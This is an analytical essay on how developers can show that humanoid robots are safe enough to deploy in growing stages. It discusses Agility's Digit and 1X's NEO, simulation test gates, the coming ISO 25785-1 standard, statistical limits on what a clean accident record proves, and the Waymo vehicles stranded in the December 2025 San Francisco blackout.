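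About 35% of the evenly spaced moments from the real robot's runs of an ordinary carrying job were unsafe, meaning that pressing the stop button would have led to a failure. In most of these cases, the feet stayed in place but the upper body hit something, because the stopping routine didn't account for nearby objects. A better routine might prevent many of these failures. With the current routine and the same share of unsafe moments, out of every 1,000 moments the monitor would miss about 21 of the 350 unsafe ones and raise about 195 false alarms.

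In simulation, the monitor recognised 74.7% of unsafe moments on floors with more grip than those in its training, down from 88.8%. The robot's feet held fast where they would normally have slipped a little, and it tipped over them.

A more cautious threshold detects more dangerous moments but interrupts the work more often. At the most cautious setting tested, the monitor correctly identified 99.4% of unsafe moments but only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99% meets the risk reduction required for SIL 2, the second of four levels in industrial functional safety. That claim goes too far, because the figure comes from one simulated task and certification also examines the hardware and how engineers developed the software. The standing pose also needs power, so it offers no protection if the battery fails.

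In response, Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and plans to deliver it in 2027. The company designed it for what it calls cooperative safety, in which the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance and without barriers. According to Claims Journal, Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people that it is about to move. Sitting makes sense because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall.

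For a rough estimate of a safe distance, suppose the robot walks at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person and stops one second later. In that time, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.9 metres, and the robot covers about 0.7. If the stop fails and the robot topples, its height adds another 1.7 metres, for a total of 4.3. Few warehouse aisles have that much room, so the robot would have to slow down or sit well before anyone came near.

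The robot's sensors may also miss someone coming round a corner. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a handheld stop control and on systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. The press account of the launch still describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels.

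### The home

A home usually has neither a fence nor trained staff. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who lists children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects among the difficulties. Since the robot will sometimes bump into people, developers try to make contact less harmful.

The best-known example is NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the American-Norwegian company 1X. It weighs about 30 kg, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. If its centre of mass is a metre up, a fall releases about 290 joules, compared with 780 for an 80 kg robot. Even a robot this light can badly hurt a toddler, and carrying its maximum load of 25 kg at the same height adds another 245 joules.

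The arms matter as well as the total weight. In a simple model where an arm coasts into a person and the contact acts like a spring, the peak force is

*F* = *v*√(*mk*)

where *v* is the arm's speed, *m* its effective mass and *k* the stiffness of the contact. An effective mass of 4 kg at 1 metre per second, with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, gives 200 newtons. With a quarter of the mass and half the speed, the force is 50 newtons. Padding lowers *k*, and 1X dresses NEO in a soft knit suit. It also moves slowly, as Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports.

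The formula leaves out the motor, which may keep pushing after contact. A compliant drive limits this danger by giving way when something pushes back. NEO's motors pull synthetic tendons, which limit the force it can exert by accident. The robot must still be strong enough for useful work, and NEO can lift up to 70 kg.

A soft robot can also do harm without hitting anyone. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, give the examples of leaving a blanket on a space heater, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and mixing bleach with ammonia while cleaning. Each movement may be gentle, but the danger depends on what the objects are and who is there.

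Blocking whole tasks removes some of these hazards. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, cooking will be completely blocked on the first NEOs, and owners will be able to mark rooms that the robot may not enter. But a robot that never cooks can still put a plastic bowl on a hot stove while tidying up, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every constraint of this kind. Blocking also makes a robot less useful, since one barred from the bathroom cannot clean it.

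1X offers teleoperation for tasks that NEO has not learned. The owner schedules a session and lets a company employee connect to the robot. The employee sees through its cameras and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. Lights on the robot's head change colour during the session, and 1X promises to blur people in the video. Each session also provides training data.

A human operator can recognise a hazard that the software would miss, but remote control can also fail. SMARTmania reports that NEO almost fell while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial, although a person was steering it. A Tesla robot collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected, according to SlashGear. A robot could instead ask for help whenever it is unsure, but Sinha and colleagues warn that too many requests would overwhelm the operators and cause delays. 1X's experts work in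 scheduled sessions, so they offer no protection when a fault appears while NEO is working alone. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere, but they may be less skilled than 1X's experts.

### Agility and 1X compared

Agility starts with a strong robot and keeps people away from it, while 1X has built a gentler robot and is taking it directly to the most difficult kind of site.

| | Agility's Digit | 1X's NEO |
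|---|---|---|
| First sites | Factories and warehouses | Employees' homes |
| Main early protection | Fenced workcell | Light, soft body and informed first users |
| Next stage | Shared floor with trained workers, from 2027 | Customers' homes |
| Human control | Staff on site who can stop the robot | Remote experts for unfamiliar tasks |
| Later plans | Retail, health care and eventually homes | Production of more than 100,000 a year |

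1X does not appear to have begun customer deliveries. In April 2026, according to its *NEO Factory* (2026), 1X was giving its own staff priority for new robots to test at home. It promised to ship the first customers' robots in 2026. In November, SMARTmania still wrote about the first owners in the future tense, and by 5 December no news outlet seems to have reported a delivery. Customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027.

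Employees' homes are a good intermediate stage because the testers know the robot is unfinished and can report faults directly to the engineers. But they may avoid its weaknesses without realizing it, whereas a customer's grandmother or four-year-old would not.

1X took orders for 10,000 robots in five days and has built a factory that can make that many a year. The company says it is pursuing the "fastest path to physical AI" through higher production (1X, 2026). If 500 employees had a NEO at home, the next stage, delivery to 10,000 customers, would be twenty times larger and would involve new people and new homes at the same time. 1X has announced production targets but no safety result that would make it pause deliveries.

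1X's factory records trace every robot down to its individual components and the torque used to assemble them, so the company could quickly identify the owners of a faulty batch. 1X has also cut the time from a computer design to a walking robot from a year to a month. That speeds up repairs, but evidence from one version may not apply to the next.

Agility's sequence gives better protection against unforeseen faults, because the first people to work near the robots without a fence will be trained workers. But Digit 5 loses the fence at the same time as it gains redesigned legs, new sensors, more kinds of work and a load limit of 50 pounds, up from about 35. If one of these robots falls on somebody in 2027, engineers will have many possible causes to examine. Customers could avoid much of this difficulty by first running Digit 5 in the old fenced cells, with the old tasks and loads.

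### What a gate can consist of

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, proposes a gate for robot arms that pick up and place objects in simulation. A control program has to meet five thresholds together:

- It grasps the object successfully at least 92% of the time.
- Its average time per task is no more than 1.1 times that of a reference controller.
- It has no collisions.
- It drops the object in at most 3% of runs.
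- It misses the object no more than 1.2 times as often as the reference controller.

The gate also needs a good choice of test conditions. *ROBOGATE* varies eight: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, balance and position, the number of obstacles, and errors in the robot's sense of its own joints. Kim searched the combinations in two stages. The first spread 20,000 runs evenly across them, half on a Franka Panda arm and half on a UR5e arm, for which only five conditions varied. The second added 10,000 Franka runs in the region where the first had found success rates between 30% and 70%. In that region, small changes in conditions decide whether the robot succeeds. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

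Kim used the Franka results to build a statistical model of which conditions lead to failure. Given one failed run and one successful run, the model rates the failed one as riskier 75.4% of the time when based on the first stage alone, and 78.0% when the second stage is added. Guessing would give 50%. It is unclear how much of this small gain came from the targeting, because Kim reports the same 75.4% for the 10,000 first-stage Franka runs and for 20,000 evenly spread runs. Only 31% of the second-stage runs landed in the intended region, while Kim expected about 40% from even sampling within the narrowed ranges.

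The search is more useful for setting operating conditions. Kim derives the friction μ at which the Franka succeeds half the time with an object of *m* kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

This gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. (Kim's text has 0.62 for the second, which does not follow from the equation.) But a robot that fails half the time should not pass the gate. Solving the same model for the gate's 92% success rate gives 1.11 for the light object, close to the highest friction tested, and a value far outside the tested range for the heavy one. On this evidence, the Franka should handle only light objects with very high friction.

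*ROBOGATE* also includes a fixed list of 68 industrial scenarios. A scripted controller succeeded in all 68, although scripted control of the same arm had failed in two-thirds of the evenly spread runs. A developer who tested only the listed scenarios would have missed those failures.

Seven learned models succeeded in none of the 68. One was a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, which scored 97.65% on a well-known test in another simulator. Kim concludes that academic benchmarks do not predict readiness for industrial work. The result shows that a model can score high in one simulator and fail in another. But a total failure, even in the easiest scenarios, may partly reflect how Kim connected the models to the simulator. Kim rejects this explanation because the scripted controller worked. But a scripted controller probably doesn't rely on the camera images, so its success would not rule out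 a problem with them.

The GR00T model missed every object but still scored 49 out of 100 for overall confidence on *ROBOGATE*, because it moved quickly and hit nothing. Averaging safety with performance can hide a complete failure in either, which is a good reason to require all five thresholds separately.

A success rate also treats every failure alike, although a dropped kettle can do far more harm than a dropped sponge. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, define the impact of a failure as the probability that it leads to a harmful interaction, multiplied by the severity of that interaction. A robot can then choose movements that minimise the cost of moving plus the total impact on everything nearby. For example, it might carry hot water on the side away from a person.

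This works well for unforeseen failures because the developer does not need to know why the robot might fail. A robot can drop a load for many reasons, some of them unknown, but the consequences depend mostly on what is underneath. A gate could set a maximum impact for a dropped load, a limp arm or a complete collapse at any point in the task.

The researchers also built FailBench, a simulator that can disable joints, distort sensor readings or weaken the grip while a robot is moving. In their experiment, an arm carried an object across a table along four paths. They assigned a severity of 10 to some items on the table and 2 to the others. They ran each path 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop each time, so about 15 drops per path.

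| Path | Cost of movement | Predicted impact | Observed impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The predictions were close for paths 3 and 4 but about ten times too low for path 1 and thirteen times too low for path 2. These errors would have led to a bad decision, because path 2 scores best overall on the predicted figures, but its observed impact was 14 times that of path 3. The samples are small, and the prediction method is crude. It checks how much the carried object overlaps other things when seen from above, and ignores the possibility that the object flies sideways or rolls after it lands. The experiment covered only dropped objects, so it is unknown how well FailBench can predict the impact of a falling humanoid.

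Simulation lets developers repeat dangerous events thousands of times without hurting anyone, but somebody has to choose which conditions to vary. *ROBOGATE* varies friction and mass because Kim included them, but it would never reveal that a child might hang from the arm. The simulated physics may also be wrong. Kim has not yet checked the failure boundaries on a real robot, though a trial of 500 runs is planned.

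Real trials, unlike simulations, include details that nobody thought to model, but they are slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. Sinha and colleagues recommend combining many imperfect simulations with a limited number of physical tests, grading failures by severity and continuing to evaluate the robot after release. For a humanoid, a gate might start with a search for failures in simulation, repeat a sample of the worst cases with a padded dummy, and then require a period of supervised work at the current stage.

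### ISO 25785-1 and the wait until 2028

For now, developers largely set their own criteria for moving robots from one stage to the next. ISO 25785-1 would give them a common set of safety requirements for robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the standard will cover all significant hazards when people use the robot as intended or misuse it in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications.

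Each existing standard leaves out something essential. BSI, the British standards body, identifies most of these gaps, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025) identifies another, the exclusion of places open to the public.

| Standard | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their integration | The risks of moving around; for the robots themselves, sites open to the public |
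| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Machines that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those in homes | Industrial sites |

ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots, but that too excludes machines that balance actively. The underlying problem, Prather and Keller explain, is that most robot standards are written for machines that are bolted down or stay upright without active balancing.

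The new standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover NEO in a living room or a dancing robot in a shopping mall. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore not have covered most of the injuries to spectators in China. ISO refers makers of robots for other settings to standards such as ISO 13482.

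According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, drafting of the ISO standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is due in mid-2028. Committee members are reviewing a draft. Once they agree on it, ISO's wider membership must comment and vote.

Until then, apart from their legal obligations, makers rely on older standards, outside inspections and their own tests. Agility has its fenced cells inspected and is helping to write the new standard. Embodied AI designed AIR under ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, and avoided the balance problem by using wheels. 1X deliberately breaks parts in a reliability laboratory and runs trials in employees' homes.

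Digit 5 should reach customers in 2027, before the standard that would cover it is in place. Prather and Keller argue that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people. If they are right, 1X's first deliveries to customers will come too early, however well the home trials have gone.

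## How much safety a clean record can show

Suppose 1X's trials in employees' homes end without an injury. The company would then have a clean record, meaning a period of operation with no harmful event of a given kind. A clean record makes high accident rates implausible but is much weaker evidence against low ones. A rate too low to notice among a hundred robots can still mean thousands of injuries a year among 100,000.

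### The rule of three

If harmful events happen independently and at a steady rate of *r* per robot-hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* robot-hours is e^(−*rn*). The higher the rate, the luckier a developer must be to see none. Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

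95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. One event in the period raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*.

A hundred robots working ten hours a day for a year accumulate 365,000 robot-hours. If they hurt nobody, the upper bound on the injury rate is about one per 122,000 robot-hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 robots on the same schedule would work 365 million robot-hours and cause about 3,000 injuries a year. The true figure may be far lower, or zero, but a year without accidents in the small fleet is not enough to show that.

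Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of such a clean record would be at most 5%. The figure is easy to misread as the chance that the true rate lies below the bound.

The rule is a quick way to check a gate. A company that requires 20,000 robot-hours without a fall near a person, as in the warehouse example at the start, still can't rule out one such fall every 6,700 robot-hours. If it runs 500 robots for eight hours a day, that could mean about three falls near people every five days. Agility's Digit robots have worked 65,000 hours. Even if none of their falls in that time would have hurt a person standing nearby, 1,000 unfenced robots working ten hours a day could still cause about 170 injuries a year.

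Suppose a developer wants to show in advance that a fleet of 100,000 robots will injure at most one person a year. It would need about 1.1 billion robot-hours without an injury, which would take 100 robots 3,000 years. The robots must also be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If their true injury rate is half the target, they have only a 22% chance of passing. At a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%.

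### The same arithmetic for cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

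That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars kill people about as often as human drivers do, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

Measuring more frequent events takes far less driving. By the same formula, 3.9 million clean miles would be enough for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. A humanoid developer can likewise measure falls long before it can measure serious injuries. But to estimate the injury rate from the fall rate, it must know how often a fall seriously injures someone, and that fraction changes once people work near the robots without a fence.

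Some readers have objected to the choice of a hundred cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), of City St George's, University of London, answered in the same thread that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, which is a different problem from judging a vehicle that already operates on a large scale.

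Jones's arithmetic is right, but Strigini's answer is the one that matters for staged deployment. A fleet of 100,000 humanoids would accumulate 365,000 robot-hours in less than four hours of work, but only by exposing people to the robots on the scale that the evidence was supposed to justify.

Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers, although Koopman (2025), in the same thread, points out that human accident rates vary widely with conditions and are hard to determine. Humanoids have no comparable benchmark, so a developer has to choose a safety target and defend it.

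### Adding what the developer already believed

The rule of three uses only the robot-hours and the absence of events. Developers usually know more. They have analysed hazards, run simulations and perhaps built a simple independent safety system, and this gives them some confidence before the first robot starts work.

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such confidence with new evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible accident rate, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Specifying the whole prior is difficult. An engineer might defend a 90% chance that a door switch has no dangerous design fault, but would have little basis for saying how the other 10% divides among the possible failure rates. When there have been few or no accidents, the conclusion can depend heavily on that division.

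Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem by requiring engineers to specify only the part of the prior they can defend. They then calculate the worst case among all priors consistent with that part. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use this method to decide how fast a fleet may grow. They use the term "confidence bootstrapping" for the familiar practice of justifying larger-scale operation by safe operation on a small scale.

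Suppose there is a 90% chance that a particular kind of fault is absent. If so, a clean record is certain, and so is a clean future. If the fault is present, let *y* be the chance that it would have stayed hidden throughout the operation so far. Over a further period with *m* times as much operation, the chance that it stays hidden both before and after is *y*^(1+*m*). By Bayes' theorem, the chance of no event in the new period, given the clean record, is:

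(0.9 + 0.1*y*^(1+*m*)) / (0.9 + 0.1*y*)

Nobody knows *y*, so the method uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest result. The worst fault has a *y* somewhere in between, because the clean record has practically ruled out a fault that shows up often (*y* close to 0), and a fault that rarely shows up (*y* close to 1) will probably stay hidden in the next period too.

For a new period with the same amount of operation (*m* = 1), the worst value of *y* is about 0.49. At that value, the clean record reduces the probability of a fault from 10% to 5.1%. A fault would have a 51% chance of causing an event in the new period, so the overall chance of an event is 2.6%, and the guaranteed chance of no event is about 97.4%. For ten times as much operation, the worst *y* is 0.78, and the guarantee falls to 92.7%.

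The same calculation with other priors shows how much depends on them.

| Prior chance that the fault is absent | Next period 1% as long | Equally long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | 48.1% | 15.7% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.96% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Length here means the total amount of operation, so ten times as many robots working for the same number of days count as a period ten times as long. The clean record can provide most of the evidence that a very small step is safe, but for a tenfold step the guarantee is only slightly better than the prior. If the prior is zero, the formula guarantees nothing for any step, however long the record.

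After a clean record, the rule of three leaves open as many as 30 events in a period ten times as long. The Bayesian calculation gives at least a 92.7% chance of none, because it starts from the engineer's 90% prior probability that the fault is absent. The two results are consistent, since that prior accounts for the whole difference.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar calculation for Kalra and Paddock's problem. They assumed some prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, then calculated how many miles without a death the cars would need to show only that they were no worse. With 90% prior confidence, the cars needed 69 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With 10%, they needed 476 million. With about 50%, the formula gives roughly the same answer as Kalra and Paddock's.

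A developer who is confident enough beforehand can reduce the required testing by three-quarters, but experience suggests caution about such confidence. Bishop and colleagues recall that the Space Shuttle's early software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The Ariane 5 rocket's first control system was certain to destroy it. Both systems were expensive, and engineers had checked them carefully.

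### How fast the fleet may grow

A developer who has chosen a required level of confidence can turn the formula round and ask how much further operation the record supports. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the confidence horizon:

*T*(horizon) = *k* × *T*(past)

The multiplier *k* depends on the prior and the required confidence. For a 95% chance of no event, a prior of 0.82 gives *k* = 1, a prior of 0.9 gives 3 and a prior of 0.92 gives 5.

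The horizon is an amount of operation, such as robot-hours, and a bigger fleet uses it up in less time. With a constant fleet and *k* = 5, two clean months support the next ten, so a year-long pilot that starts well is covered to its end. If a factory adds robots at a steady rate, the total operation grows with the square of time. After a time *t* from the start of production, the horizon *h* then satisfies (*t* + *h*)² = (*k* + 1)*t*², so:

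*h* = (√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*

With *k* = 5, a clean year now supports about another 1.45 years instead of five. The production rate does not affect this result as long as it is constant. If the factory quadruples its output after five clean years, the horizon drops immediately from 7.2 years to 4.5, and takes three more clean years to return to 7.2.

In one worked example, a company runs five vehicles at a restricted site, such as a mine, for two years. Those 120 clean vehicle-months support another 600 vehicle-months of operation at 95% confidence. That would last ten years with five vehicles, but only ten months if the company started adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps this horizon above 15 months.

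In a second example, a developer tests cars on public roads. The developer is 80% confident before testing that the accident rate is at most 1 in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident during the tests, so *k* is 3. It runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If those 13 car-months pass without an accident, they support another 39 car-months, or 4.3 months for nine cars. The calculation treats a rate this low as zero, which is acceptable for about the first 100 car-months if each car drives 10,000 km a month.

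If each stage uses all the further operation that the record so far supports, the fleet can grow exponentially. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* gives an example in which one vehicle operating for a year supports five more vehicle-years, and the total of six then supports another thirty.

The same rule would let humanoid deployments grow surprisingly fast. With 100-day stages and *k* = 5, a developer could go from 100 robots to 500, then 3,000, then 18,000, and reach 108,000 after 400 clean days. At each step, there would be at least a 95% chance of no event in the next stage. The 5% risks do not keep adding up, because with a 92% chance that there is no fault at all, the chance of any event ever happening cannot exceed 8%.

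There are two good reasons to hesitate before releasing 108,000 strong robots on the basis of 400 days. Hardly any developer could defend a 92% prior for a robot controlled by a learned policy, and the guarantee covers only the chance of a first event. If the 8% possibility turns out to be true, the harm continues until someone corrects the fault, and it grows with the fleet according to the formula for expected injuries. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the number of accidents sometimes matters more than whether one occurs, and that their model would need extending to cover this. A developer should therefore treat the horizon as an upper limit on growth and also apply the limit on expected injuries.

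### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, argued in a lecture summarised in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that bootstrapping, or using accident-free tests to justify further tests, exposes road users to undue risk. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), list three schemes: accumulating miles, deploying in phases, and arguing that the system is "probably perfect". The last closely resembles the 90% prior above. Koopman concluded that testing without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping does not make it safe.

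The objection also applies to software updates. Many companies send an update to a small part of the fleet first and release it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. In Koopman's view, this has the same defect, because it exposes the people near the first vehicles to software whose safety nobody has established.

The alternative is to base each expansion on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a humanoid, the developer might argue that the robot detects people in time, can stop without falling, and moves too slowly to injure anyone if detection fails. The evidence for each claim could come from analysis, simulation, laboratory tests and supervised work. Koopman has long favoured updating such a case during operation, using accidents and earlier signs of trouble, such as near misses. The developer would then expand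 because it has good reasons to think each hazard is under control, and would use operation to check those reasons.

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is valid only if neither the system nor its use changes. Past operation must also be a fair sample of future operation, and a handful of vehicles cannot sample every place where a large fleet will work. A single accident removes all the guaranteed confidence, because it disproves the assumption that the system has no fault.

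They also doubt that complex machine-learning software could have a substantial chance of being entirely free of faults, though a simple safety system might. For complex software, they suggest starting from a belief that the failure rate is below some small figure, but the guarantee can then never be better than that figure allows. If the developer starts from a limit of one failure in 1,000 tasks, even a billion clean tasks will not lower that limit without other evidence. They consider the method suitable for vehicles with limited tasks in controlled places, perhaps for their whole working lives, but only for the early period of cars on public roads.

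Koopman is therefore right about a developer whose whole argument is that nothing has gone wrong yet. Mathematically, a clean record gives no guarantee if the prior confidence in safety is zero. Frequent updates also limit what even a large fleet's record can show. If each weekly update makes the earlier record irrelevant, a clean week can never rule out three accidents the next week in a fleet of the same size.

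The objection to phased updates is weaker. Sending new software to every robot at once would expose more people to any new fault, and withholding it may leave a known fault in place. Releasing it in phases is often the least dangerous choice, even though it proves little about safety.

A safety case can also be wrong, as the Ariane 5 engineers discovered. It leaves out unforeseen failures, so a developer still needs a way to find them. The two approaches fit together fairly well because the safety case provides the prior, and the confidence horizon limits how far the developer may rely on it before gathering more evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) recommend strict monitoring during operation and "backup" arguments for more modest claims that can be held with higher confidence. For example, a developer could argue that even if a robot's people-detector fails, the robot is too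 light to crush anyone.

The remaining disagreement is about how much risk bystanders should bear. In the test-car example, the developer accepts up to a 10% chance of an accident. Calculating that risk is better than not knowing it, but doesn't make it acceptable to a pedestrian who never agreed to the test. Humanoid developers have an advantage over car developers here. They can collect many hours of data on falls, dropped loads and failed stops behind a fence, with nobody in reach, whereas a test on a public road involves the public from the first day. Koopman's objection applies to humanoids mainly once they operate outside the fence.

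### Evidence from a different setting

Every stage of a deployment changes something, so a developer needs to know how much of the old record still applies. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and is about to move to another. As before, the aim is 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers.

| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car | Clean miles needed in the new city |
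|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If there is a 1% doubt that the car is as safe in the new city as in the first, it must drive 19 million miles there. If confidence is only 80%, it needs more than twice as many miles as it did in the first city. This apparent paradox arises because the calculation for the first city began with a strong prior about the car's safety there, while the calculation for the second has only the weaker belief that the car is no less safe. The same figures apply when the software changes instead of the city.

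More clean driving in the old city reduces the number of miles needed in the new one, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, each additional clean mile increases the number needed, because a longer record increasingly favours the possibility that the car is exceptionally safe in the old city but not in the new one.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao apply a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They start with 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The 90% reflects the smaller share of difficult scenarios in summer, which is 9% compared with 14% in winter. They aim to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

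With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the reported confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, and further winter driving adds almost nothing. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace an estimated 120 summer ones.

Even these modest gains look too large. The paper omits its proof, and the following beliefs satisfy all its stated assumptions:

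- a 70% chance that the car fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons
- a 10% chance that it never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer
- a 10% chance that it fails slightly more than once in 1,000 in both
- a 10% chance that it always fails in winter but only once in 10,000 in summer

For someone with these beliefs, the winter record raises confidence only from 82.7% to 84.7%. The beliefs are odd, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover them, so the correct guarantee can't be higher than 84.7%. This strengthens the main lesson that evidence from an old setting is a poor substitute for evidence from the new one.

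Staged deployment makes the substitution even harder, because these calculations depend on the new setting probably being no worse than the old one, and a cautious developer starts in the easiest setting and moves to harder ones. Nobody could be 90% confident that a family home is no more dangerous for a humanoid than a fenced cell. In Zhao and colleagues' model, if the developer is 90% confident about the old setting but at most 10% confident that the new one is no worse, the guaranteed confidence about the new setting is zero, whatever the old record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for later work, so their results do not cover a robot that gets new software when it moves to a new setting.

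A developer can still use some evidence from one stage in the next by considering each kind of failure separately. For example, a fenced robot's record of knee-motor failures stays useful outside the fence if the loads and movements stay the same.

### Records that leave out details

The other August paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), considers what happens when the records are too coarse. Its example is a program that watches a self-driving car and decides whether to intervene. The program can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, but some logs show only that it failed, not in which way. A humanoid's people-detector can fail in the same two ways.

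Salako and Muhammad found that showing a given level of safety takes the same number of clean decisions whether or not the log would have recorded the type of failure.

After a single failure, the type of error can greatly change how much more evidence an assessor needs. In one example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence in an extremely low failure rate, and the program then makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first error. To restore confidence, an assessor who ignores the type of error would ask for roughly ten billion more correct decisions, while one who considers it would ask for about ten trillion, a thousand times as many.

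In another version, no amount of further operation is enough, because the assessor cannot rule out that good software never makes one of the two types of error. A single error of that type could then prove that the software is not good. The assessor who ignored the type used worst-case mathematics to be cautious, but the worst case covered only the possibilities that the assessor could tell apart using the log.

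This is a reason for robot makers to keep detailed logs from the first day, before anyone knows which details will matter. A log that records only that the robot stopped is of little use to an engineer who later needs to know whether it stopped for a person or a shadow.

Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption, used in all the calculations here, that events are independent. If the assessor doubts it at all, the guaranteed confidence first rises as the clean record grows, then falls, eventually to zero. Unreliable software can run for a long time without failing if conditions stay easy, so a very long clean record may mainly be evidence that conditions were easy.

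Suppose the hundred warehouse robots with 365,000 clean robot-hours had a person within reach only 2% of the time. They then have only 7,300 hours in which they could have hit anyone, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one injury per 2,400 such hours. If the company moves the robots to a busier floor, where someone is within reach half the time, a year's work there will include 182,500 hours of exposure. The company would conclude that it could rule out more than three injuries in that year if it counted all robot-hours alike, but the bound based only on hours near people allows for up to 75.

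## Failures that a small fleet does not reveal

A small fleet may miss a fault because it is rare, as the rule of three shows. Other failures stay hidden because they require many robots in one place, or a fault that strikes all the robots together. Still others depend on surroundings the robots have not yet entered, or on habits that people take months to form. A long record without failures may contain very little evidence about any of these.

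### Too many robots waiting for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes waits for a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution during early deployment, and that the check had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars sent more requests than the workers could answer promptly, and some cars were left waiting at dark junctions.

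Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more exact account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Over the eleven hours, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car, although ordinary congestion caused some of them. After more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and after the others people had to retrieve it.

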